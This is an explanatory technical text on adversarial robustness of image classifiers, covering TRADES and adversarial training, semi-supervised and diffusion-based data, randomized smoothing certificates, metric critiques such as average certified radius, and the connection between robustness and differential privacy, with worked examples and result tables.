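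RobustBench's current CIFAR-10 leader has a standard risk of 6.32% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%, about eight points below the estimate of 82%. Changed true labels could explain part of that gap, but the 284 changed images counted in the human study would account for less than three points.

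## Training for stable predictions

The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench was trained with TRADES, a loss that penalizes unstable predictions. TRADES modifies an earlier method, adversarial training. Madry and colleagues' version of adversarial training searches the ball around each training image for a perturbation that raises the loss for the recorded label, then adjusts the network to lower the loss on the perturbed copy. The search, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats small FGSM steps and returns to the nearest point of the ball whenever a step leaves it. On CIFAR-10, a typical search takes ten steps of 2/255 in a ball of radius 8/255.

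Training only on unperturbed images can leave a classifier with small weights on many irrelevant features, which an attacker can exploit as described earlier. Suggala and colleagues prove that if those features are always zero in the training data, gradient descent never corrects their random initial weights, because the weights don't affect the classifier's output on that data. The resulting classifier can be almost completely vulnerable to this attack even if it is as accurate as possible.

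### How TRADES separates accuracy from stability

TRADES starts from the earlier split of label-based risk into standard risk and boundary error, the share of images with a correct prediction that a perturbation can change. Boundary error can't exceed prediction-change risk, so

label-based risk ≤ standard risk + prediction-change risk,

and only standard risk needs labels.

Gradient descent needs smooth losses, so TRADES replaces the two counts on the right. With two classes, let the label y be −1 or +1, and let the sign of the score f(x) give the prediction. A perturbation changes the prediction if f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs, which makes their product negative. The method minimizes the average of

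φ(y·f(x)) + max over x′ in the ball of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ),

where φ is a loss such as the hinge loss, max(1 − t, 0) for a product t, and a smaller λ gives stability more weight.

Suppose λ = 1, the score is 2 on the original image, and the lowest score in the ball is 0.25. The stability term is 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, whether the label is +1 or −1. The label term is 0 if the label is +1 and 3 if the label is −1, in which case the prediction is wrong.

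For more than two classes, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* extends the method heuristically. The label term becomes cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the recorded label. The stability term compares the network's probabilities on x with those on x′, usually by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the sum of p·log(p/q) over the classes, where p is a class's probability on x and q is its probability on x′. A weight β = 1/λ multiplies the stability term.

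If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.4 on the perturbed copy, with "dog" as the only other class, the divergence is 0.55. If the probability falls only to 0.6, the prediction is still "cat" but the divergence is 0.23. The stability term therefore penalizes some perturbations that prediction-change risk does not count.

### Why the search needs a small push

The divergence is zero when x′ = x and can't be negative, so it has a minimum at the original image and its gradient there is zero. A gradient search that started at the original image would never move, and the network would seem perfectly stable.

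The gradient of the loss TRADES uses to search for a perturbation is zero at x, so TRADES adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the pixels before the first step. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't need this noise, because its loss measures the distance from the label and normally has a nonzero gradient there. Searching without the label also prevents the perturbation from leaking the label to the network.

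### The constant classifier and the weight on stability

A network that gives every image the same probabilities has zero divergence everywhere, so it minimizes the stability term without learning anything about the images. Training therefore needs the label term as well.

With ten equally common classes, a constant network has the lowest loss when it gives each class a probability of 0.1. Its label loss is ln 10, or about 2.30, and its stability loss is 0. Suppose another network has an average label loss of 0.5. With β = 6, a common choice, its total loss is higher than the constant network's if its average worst-case divergence is above 0.3. A large β can therefore give an uninformative network a lower total loss than an accurate but unstable one.

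*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* reports how the weight affected a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, under a 20-step attack of radius 0.031. The table shows the paper's accuracy figures as risks. As with the earlier RobustBench figures, the last two columns give the lower and upper limits on prediction-change risk.

| Weight on stability | Standard risk | Boundary error | Label-based risk |
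|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.69% | 64.78% | 73.47% |
| 1 | 12.99% | 42.33% | 55.32% |
| 3 | 16.18% | 34.15% | 50.33% |
| 5 | 18.28% | 31.08% | 49.36% |

Raising the weight from 3 to 5 reduced boundary error by 3.07 points but increased standard risk by 2.10 points, so label-based risk fell by less than a point. Someone who tuned the weight by boundary error alone would overestimate the benefit about threefold. The trade-off was much milder on MNIST with a radius of 0.1. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 there improved robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered ordinary accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

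In the original tests on CIFAR-10, TRADES with a weight of 6 had a robust accuracy of 56.61%, compared with 47.04% for Madry and colleagues' adversarial training. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) used a stronger attack in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, which reduced the robust accuracy of TRADES to 52.58%. Their own version of adversarial training, on a network of the same depth, reached 47.10% under that attack. The gap was smaller still when Pang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with both methods. Under AutoAttack, TRADES reached 49.14% and adversarial training 48.39%. TRADES was also about a percentage point less accurate on unperturbed images.

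One weakness of the stability term in TRADES is that it pulls the outputs for an image and its perturbed copy together even if the original prediction is wrong, as *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out. This can produce a stable error, although the label term works against it. MART, a follow-up method from 2020, handles correctly classified and misclassified images separately and adds a further boundary term for the misclassified ones.

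### Virtual adversarial training

Penalizing changes in a network's own predictions is an older idea than TRADES. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) used it in *Virtual Adversarial Training* to improve ordinary accuracy when few images have labels. Their method adds a stability term, averaged over labelled and unlabelled images, to the usual loss on the labelled ones. In this term, the network's current output serves as a "virtual" label.

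They illustrate the effect with 8 labelled points and 1,000 unlabelled ones in a plane. At first, the decision boundary cuts through clusters of points, so small movements of points near it change their predictions. The stability term moves the boundary out of the clusters, and all points in a cluster then get the same prediction, determined by the labels.

Miyato and colleagues also had to work around the zero gradient at the original image. Near that image, the divergence from a small perturbation r is approximately ½ rᵀHr, where the matrix H describes how sharply the divergence curves in each direction. The most damaging direction is the one with the greatest curvature, H's leading eigenvector. To find it, the method starts with a random direction d and repeatedly replaces it with Hd, rescaled to length 1. Each replacement needs only one gradient, computed a tiny distance from the image.

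For example, if the curvature is 9 along one axis and 1 along the other, the direction (0.6, 0.8) becomes (5.4, 0.8), or about (0.99, 0.15) after rescaling. One replacement brings the vector close to the direction of greatest curvature, and one was usually enough in the experiments. But the approximation gives r and −r the same value, so it doesn't show which of them leads towards the decision boundary.

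With 100 labelled MNIST digits, the method had a test error of 1.36%, compared with 6.81% for a version that used random perturbations. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the errors were 14.87% and 18.56% on the same small network. These are standard risks, so they show that stability can help a network learn from unlabelled images, but they don't measure its resistance to attack.

### Which part of robustness needs labels

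In 2019, two groups applied the same reasoning to robust accuracy. Uesato and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network could classify 87% of test images correctly but only 46% under attack, even though its robust accuracy on training images was almost perfect. The 41-point gap, which is the boundary error, was about three times the standard risk of 13%. This suggested that the network mainly needed more images to learn stable predictions.

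Two methods use unlabelled images for training. One penalizes changes from the network's current output, as virtual adversarial training does, but uses many steps to search for the perturbation. The other first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, then uses its predictions on the unlabelled images, called pseudo-labels, in place of true labels in adversarial training. In experiments, combining the two worked best.

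*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) also used pseudo-labels, but with the TRADES loss. The table gives robust accuracy from experiments in which the researchers removed labels from part of a dataset to compare the result with training on all the true labels.

| Experiment | Labelled images only | Unlabelled images added | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
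| Uesato and colleagues, CIFAR-10: 4,000 labelled, 32,000 unlabelled | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| Uesato and colleagues, SVHN: 1,000 labelled, 60,000 unlabelled | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| Carmon and colleagues, SVHN: 73,000 labelled, 531,000 unlabelled | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |

The unlabelled images gave 91% to 96% of the gain that the same images gave with labels. Uesato and colleagues found that robust accuracy hardly changed as the share of wrong pseudo-labels rose from 7% to 23%. Even with 48% wrong, the network was 6.3 points more robust than the best one trained without unlabelled images. Training on a wrong pseudo-label can still make a network give the same answer throughout the ball around an image.

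Both groups also proved that unlabelled data can be enough in a simple model, where each input is either μ or −μ plus random noise. Multiplying each input by its label, +1 or −1, and averaging gives an estimate of μ. If 30% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, the average contains 0.7μ − 0.3μ = 0.4μ. This is shorter than μ but points the same way, and a linear classifier through the origin depends only on direction. With enough inputs, the noise averages out. In this model, Uesato and colleagues need only one labelled example, and the number of unlabelled examples they need is within a constant factor of the number of labelled examples a fully supervised method would use.

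Carmon and colleagues then added 500,000 images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled training images. They used a classifier to select images resembling the ten classes from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered by web searches. Robust accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images, and ordinary accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Standard risk therefore fell by 4.8 points and boundary error by 2.3, so most of the gain in robust accuracy came from fewer mistakes on unperturbed images. The network also became more stable, since 70% of its correct predictions stayed correct under attack, up from 65%.

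A network trained on the same extra images and their pseudo-labels, but without a stability loss, classified 96.4% of unperturbed images correctly and none under attack. Carmon and colleagues' adaptation of virtual adversarial training, which encourages stability without using pseudo-labels, was 3 to 6 points less robust than their main method. A likely reason is that pseudo-labels, like true labels, differ between images, so a network can't fit them by giving every image the same prediction.

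Uesato and colleagues gained less from the same web collection. With a network of the same depth as the TRADES model, 200,000 extra images raised robust accuracy from 52.58% to 53.35% under their strongest attack. A much deeper network reached 56.30%. With 500,000 images, robust accuracy fell to 48.99%, a drop they attribute to more images from outside the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues had trained their selection classifier to recognize such images, which may explain why 500,000 worked for them.

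### Generated images since 2021

Pseudo-labelling is still in use. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) follows the same two stages and tries to make them more efficient by using less unlabelled data. But the most robust CIFAR-10 models now learn from generated images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes a 2023 recipe as the state of the art. The recipe uses a diffusion model, a generator that learns to remove noise from images, to produce one million to 50 million training images, then trains the classifier on them with the TRADES loss. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench follows the same recipe.

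Huang and colleagues also use the diffusion model to provide target features for the classifier. During training, the classifier's internal features for an attacked image must resemble the diffusion model's features for the original. This rewards stability, but a constant network can't satisfy the requirement because the target features differ from image to image.

The table compares methods on the same architecture, WRN-28-10, under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255. The 2021 result is from Rebuffi and colleagues, as reported by Pang and colleagues.

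| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million generated images (2021) | 85.97% | 60.73% | 25.24% |
| Diffusion recipe (2023) | 92.44% | 67.31% | 25.13% |
| Diffusion recipe with feature matching (2026) | 93.17% | 67.86% | 25.31% |

Robust accuracy rose by about seven points in five years, while boundary error barely changed, so the whole improvement in label-based risk came from the reduction in standard risk. Correct predictions became slightly more stable, as 73% stayed correct under attack in the last row, compared with 71% in the first. Prediction-change risk could still have stayed at about 25.3% throughout, although its upper limit fell from 39.27% to 32.14%. Boundary error can fall further, since RobustBench's leading model, a much larger network, has a boundary error of 19.97%.

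### When the right probabilities vary

Pang and colleagues object that these losses favour networks that are too smooth. Suppose the true probability that an image shows a cat is 0.9 at x and 0.6 at a neighbour x′, perhaps because x′ is blurrier. A network that gives exactly these probabilities predicts "cat" for both images, so its prediction-change risk is zero. The TRADES stability term is still 0.23, or about 1.4 after multiplying by a weight of 6. The network could reduce this penalty by being overconfident at x′ or underconfident at x.

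Ordinary adversarial training has the same problem, since it trains the model to output the original label's probabilities throughout the ball. Pang and colleagues assume that the most probable class stays the same within the ball and object only to forcing its probability to stay the same. Their objection is narrower than Suggala and colleagues', which concerns balls where the true class changes.

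Their alternative, SCORE, requires the true probabilities at x′, which are unknown for real photographs. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate how these probabilities change with each pixel, but the estimates were too noisy for training. They relied instead on the bound described earlier, which says that SCORE and the usual robust error differ by at most a constant. Minimizing the usual error therefore also reduces an upper bound on SCORE, provided that the error is measured with a true distance, which KL divergence is not.

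Networks trained poorly with plain distances. A ResNet-18 trained with the sum of the absolute differences reached at most 47.76% accuracy under a ten-step attack, compared with 53.02% for KL divergence. The sum of the squared differences gave 54.63%, and Pang and colleagues extended their theorem to cover it. So in practice they replace KL divergence with squared error in existing methods. The new loss still compares the output at x′ with the label or prediction at x, so it penalizes the network in the cat example for giving the right probabilities.

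For TRADES on ResNet-18, the replacement raised ordinary accuracy from 81.47% to 83.50% and robust accuracy from 49.14% to 49.44%. With a million generated images and WRN-28-10, the best version reached 88.10% ordinary accuracy and 61.51% robust accuracy, compared with 85.97% and 60.73% for the 2021 method. Most of that gain seems to come from reducing the weight on stability from 6 to 4, because squared error with a weight of 6 reached 86.64% and 60.78%.

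Along with these gains, boundary error on ResNet-18 rose from 32.33% to 34.06%, because accuracy increased much more without an attack than under one. The network's prediction-change risk could therefore have increased even though both accuracies improved.

Pang and colleagues evaluated their networks with the original labels, arguing that this gives the same result as SCORE's own criterion if the most probable class never changes within the ball. The human tests on attacked CIFAR-10 images suggest that the class sometimes does change. The original objection also concerned the accuracy of the probabilities near an image, and the evaluation can't show whether this has improved because it checks only the predicted class.

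Later results don't settle whether squared error is better. The 2023 recipe kept the TRADES loss and reached 67.31% on WRN-28-10, above Pang and colleagues' 61.51%, but it also used better generated images. A fair test would train the same network on the same images once with each loss, tune the stability weight separately for each, and compare the probabilities as well as the predictions.

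## Certificates and randomized classifiers

Certificates give an upper bound on prediction-change risk, while attacks give a lower bound. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation smaller than some radius, called the certified radius, changes the prediction on a particular image. The proof doesn't use the image's true label, so a classifier can have a large certified radius around a photograph of a cat that it classifies as a dog, in which case the certificate proves that the error is stable.

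Suppose a classifier has certificates at radius 0.5 for 650 of 1,000 images and classifies 600 of those 650 correctly. Its prediction-change risk on the sample is at most 35%, and its label-based risk is at most 40%. At least 5% of the images are stable errors, because the other 50 certified images are misclassified.

### Randomized smoothing

For large networks, a common source of certificates is randomized smoothing. Lécuyer and colleagues proposed it as a provable defence, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived the largest radius it can guarantee. The method takes any base classifier f and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give a noisy copy of the image. If that label has probability pA and the runner-up has probability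 pB, then g's prediction stays the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)].

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

To derive the formula for two labels, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst base classifier that fits the known probabilities. Suppose f labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat". An attacker who moves the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. The share labelled "cat" falls fastest if the boundary of the "cat" region is flat and at right angles to the move. This boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the image for 90% of the original cloud to lie on the "cat" side. After a move of 0.25, at least 78% of the copies are still on the "cat" side. After a move of 0.64, the image is on the boundary and the share falls to half.

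A base classifier with this flat boundary could exist, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone. The smoothed version of a real network may resist larger perturbations. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g, and the base classifier f may still be easy to attack.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They classify 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the most probable label, then 100,000 more to find a lower limit on its probability that holds with 99.9% confidence. They assume the runner-up has all the remaining probability, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(pA). If the lower limit on pA is 0.5 or less, the procedure abstains. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit is slightly below 1, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110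 seconds and didn't require its true label.

The simplified radius can be too conservative when there are many labels. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the formula with both probabilities can certify an image even if pA is below 0.5. For example, with σ = 0.5, pA = 0.45 and pB = 0.2, that formula gives a radius of 0.18, while the simplified version gives no certificate.

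### Certified accuracy

Researchers use labels again when they score a whole classifier. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Apart from a small chance of sampling error, it is a lower bound on robust accuracy for the test images, so one minus certified accuracy is an upper bound on label-based risk.

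The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results on 500 ImageNet images, using the best of their noise levels for each radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Noise σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Upper limit on label-based risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 51% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% | 63% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% | 81% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% | 88% |

More noise allows larger radii but also causes more mistakes on unperturbed images. These figures don't show how many of the mistakes had certificates. At radius 0.5, the upper limit on prediction-change risk would be 51% if none of the misclassified images had a certificate, and 18% if all of them did. Counting certificates without checking the labels could therefore make the classifier look much safer than it is.

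Researchers still use certified accuracy at fixed radii to compare methods, as in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026). This metric uses the original labels, so a classifier can score higher by ignoring a real change of class, as people's judgments of the certified MNIST model showed.

### Average certified radius

Certified accuracy varies with the radius, so many papers summarize it with the average certified radius. This is the average over all test images, with misclassified images assigned a radius of zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using it.

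A constant classifier can get an arbitrarily high score even though the metric uses labels. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a task with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One always gives the same label, and the other classifies every image correctly with pA = 0.9. The table shows their average certified radii for different numbers of noisy copies.

| Noisy copies per image | Constant classifier | Classifier that is always right |
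|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice even though the classifiers stay the same. Above 200 copies, the constant classifier scores higher. Its certified radius keeps growing with more copies on the half of the images it gets right, while the other classifier's average can't exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28. With the usual 100,000 copies, the constant classifier scores about 1.9.

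The radius grows very quickly as pA approaches 1. Raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76. A training method can therefore improve its score by concentrating on easy images and neglecting hard ones. To test this, Sun and colleagues designed a method that discards hard images partway through training, shows the network easy images more often, and searches for noise that fools the network on those images. The table compares it with training on ordinary Gaussian noise and with CAT-RS, the best earlier method, on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5.

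| Training method | Average certified radius | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

Sun and colleagues' method has the highest average certified radius but is 9.4 points less accurate on unperturbed images than training on ordinary noise. On ImageNet, it reproduced 85% to 97% of the improvement in average certified radius that earlier methods had made. The gains at large radii are real, and Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress, but they object that a single average hides the losses at small radii. They reviewed ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that used customized models and claimed the best results so far. Seven based that claim on the average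 and did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

Sun and colleagues recommend reporting, for each radius, the best certified accuracy across noise levels. If the number of noisy copies varies between studies, they recommend reporting the distribution of pA instead. For that comparison, pA has to be the probability of the correct label. If it were the probability of the most common label, a constant classifier would score 1 on every image.

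### Prediction-change risk for random outputs

Randomized smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies. Pinot and colleagues study classifiers that add noise once and return whatever label comes out. Such a classifier can give the same image different labels on different occasions, so a changed label doesn't show that a perturbation had any effect. They therefore compare the probabilities of the labels. If M(x) is the classifier's distribution over labels for image x, the extended prediction-change risk is

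PC-Riskα(M, ε) = Pr over x of [ some τ with ‖τ‖ ≤ α has d(M(x + τ), M(x)) > ε ].

Here d measures how different two distributions are, and ε is the difference allowed. A classifier without noise puts all the probability on one label. For such a classifier, the formula gives the ordinary prediction-change risk if d is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for different ones, and ε is below 1.

A natural choice for d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of labels. If a perturbation changes the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2. Pinot and colleagues consider this the best match for classification but hard to compute. They use the Rényi divergence instead, which for two distributions P and Q is

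D(P, Q) = 1/(λ − 1) · log Σ qᵢ(pᵢ/qᵢ)^λ.

The order λ of the Rényi divergence is a number above 1. As λ approaches 1, the Rényi divergence approaches the KL divergence that TRADES uses, and it never decreases as λ increases. A small Rényi divergence also guarantees a small total variation distance.

The Rényi divergence has another useful property, the data processing inequality: applying the same function to two random inputs can't increase the divergence between them. If noise makes an image and its perturbed copy hard to tell apart, the network's outputs for them are at least as hard to tell apart. For Gaussian noise on the pixels and perturbations of ℓ2 size up to α, the divergence is at most

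ε = λα²/(2σ²).

With a radius of 0.25, noise of 0.5 and order 1, ε is 0.0625/0.5 = 0.125. The limit applies to every image, so the extended prediction-change risk at this ε is zero. The network's weights don't appear in the formula, so an untrained network with the same noise would have the same guarantee.

Networks can also add the noise after an internal layer. In the formula, α then becomes the greatest distance that the earlier layers can create between an image and its perturbed copy. Pinot and colleagues derive similar limits for the exponential family, a wider group of noise distributions.

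### A limit on the rise in label-based risk

Their second theorem connects this stability to label-based risk. For a randomized classifier, standard risk is the probability that the label it draws is wrong. For label-based risk, the attacker chooses the perturbation that makes a wrong label most likely, without knowing what the noise will be. The theorem states that

label-based risk − standard risk ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · E[e^(−H(M(x)))].

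H is the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which measures how uncertain the output is. It is 0 if one label is certain and log 10, or about 2.30, if ten labels are equally likely. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give an entropy of about 0.2. If every image has that entropy and ε is 0.125, the limit is 1 − e^(−0.325), or about 0.28. A classifier with a standard risk of 10% would then have a label-based risk of at most 38%. As with TRADES, only the standard risk requires labels.

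To prove the theorem, Pinot and colleagues draw one label from M(x) and another, independently, from M(x + τ). If the first label is right and the second is wrong, the two differ. The rise in the probability of error therefore can't exceed the probability that the two labels differ, and this second probability doesn't depend on the true label. It equals 1 − Σ pᵢqᵢ, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of label i under M(x) and M(x + τ). It is at most 1 − e^(−D−H), where D is the KL divergence KL(p ‖ q) and H is the entropy of p.

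The limit is loose because it uses independent draws. Suppose a classifier gives ten labels equal probability for every image. No perturbation changes these probabilities, so the risk is 0.9 with or without an attack, and the true rise is 0. But two independent draws differ 90% of the time, so the theorem allows a rise of 0.9.

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, fixed this by comparing the two error probabilities directly. The rise in risk is then at most the total variation distance between the outputs, which is 0 for the uniform classifier. For Gaussian noise on the pixels, that distance is at most 2Φ(α/(2σ)) − 1. The table compares the two limits for σ = 0.5 and an output entropy of 0.2 on every image.

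| ℓ2 radius | 2019 limit on the rise in risk | 2021 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.68 |

The older limit is sometimes lower. If the outputs are nearly certain, with an entropy of 0.05, the older limit is 0.16 at a radius of 0.25, and the newer one is 0.20. Both limits are valid, so an evaluator can use the smaller.

The 2021 paper also connects these classifiers to randomized smoothing. If the most probable label leads the runner-up by at least twice the total variation limit, a perturbation can't change which label is most probable. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the top two labels, this guarantees that the most probable label stays the same within a radius of 0.52. Cohen and colleagues' formula gives a radius of 0.64 for the same values.

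### The CIFAR-10 experiments

The 2019 paper tested networks that add noise during training and use. Its attacks averaged over 80 random draws of the noise at each step, a technique called expectation over transformation. The table compares two noise levels with adversarial training. PGD limits the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm, and the Carlini and Wagner attack is designed to keep the perturbation's ℓ2 norm small.

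| Network | Unperturbed | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini and Wagner, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.6% | 46.8% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.32 | 87.6% | 56.6% | 51.2% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.5 | 82.4% | 58.7% | 48.9% |

These results are poor evidence that noise protects better than adversarial training, even though noise scored as much as 13 points higher under PGD. Pinot and colleagues warn that averaging over many more than 80 draws would weaken the results, although accuracy could not fall below the minimum their theorem guarantees. The PGD attack also seems to have been weak, since a network with no defence kept 38.4% accuracy under it, while the undefended CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench keeps none at almost the same radius.

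The guarantees don't depend on the strength of an attack. The 2021 paper reports a CIFAR-10 model with more than 82% ordinary accuracy and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against ℓ2 perturbations within a radius of 0.5. Pixel values in that paper run from −1 to 1, so the radius would be 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### When an unchanged output is the goal

An output that stays the same is useful for privacy even if it is wrong. Differential privacy requires an algorithm to give nearly the same distribution of outputs for any two databases that differ in one row, so that the output reveals little about any one person. Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019), in *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*, observe that robustness of a randomized classifier has the same form, with images in place of databases and the perturbation radius in place of the one-row difference.

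Robustness and differential privacy are equivalent if both are defined with the Rényi divergence and the extended prediction-change risk is exactly zero. A small positive risk would leave some inputs unprotected. The equivalence lets researchers use noise methods from differential privacy to defend classifiers, and Pinot, Yger and colleagues suggest adapting robustness tests to check privacy. The privacy guarantee applies to the algorithm's input, which for an image classifier is the image it is classifying. It therefore doesn't protect the people whose pictures are in the training data.

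Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, propose the certified radius as a measure of privacy. If a classifier gives the same prediction throughout the ball around an input, an observer who sees only the prediction can't tell which input in the ball produced it. Suppose the observer knows the input was one of two equally likely candidates, and one lies within the other's certified radius. If the certificate has a 1% chance of being wrong, the observer can guess correctly at most 50.5% of the time.

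Jin and colleagues tested the idea on insurance records, with a classifier that predicts whether a person is at high medical risk. The attacker knows everything about the person except their age and tries to infer it from a "high risk" prediction. Without smoothing, the attacker could narrow the age to an interval with a median length of 23.5 years. Noise of 0.6 widened this to 27.7 years and reduced accuracy from 100% to 92.9%. Noise of 1.0 widened it to 30.0 years and reduced accuracy to 84.2%.

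They also tested an attack that reconstructs the faces of people a network has learned to recognize. The attacker alters an image repeatedly and observes how the predicted label changes. Smoothing with noise of 0.05 reduced the attack's success rate from 73% to 21% and kept accuracy at 98.4%. Differentially private training reduced the success rate to 17%, but accuracy fell to 61.7%. The smoothed network always returned a label in this experiment, whether or not it could certify the prediction, so the reduction is an experimental result and not a guarantee.

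A constant classifier would be perfectly private by this measure but useless, so accuracy has to be reported alongside the radius. Smoothing also doesn't stop an attacker from using many predictions to train a copy of the model. In Jin and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, more noise made both the copy and the original less accurate.
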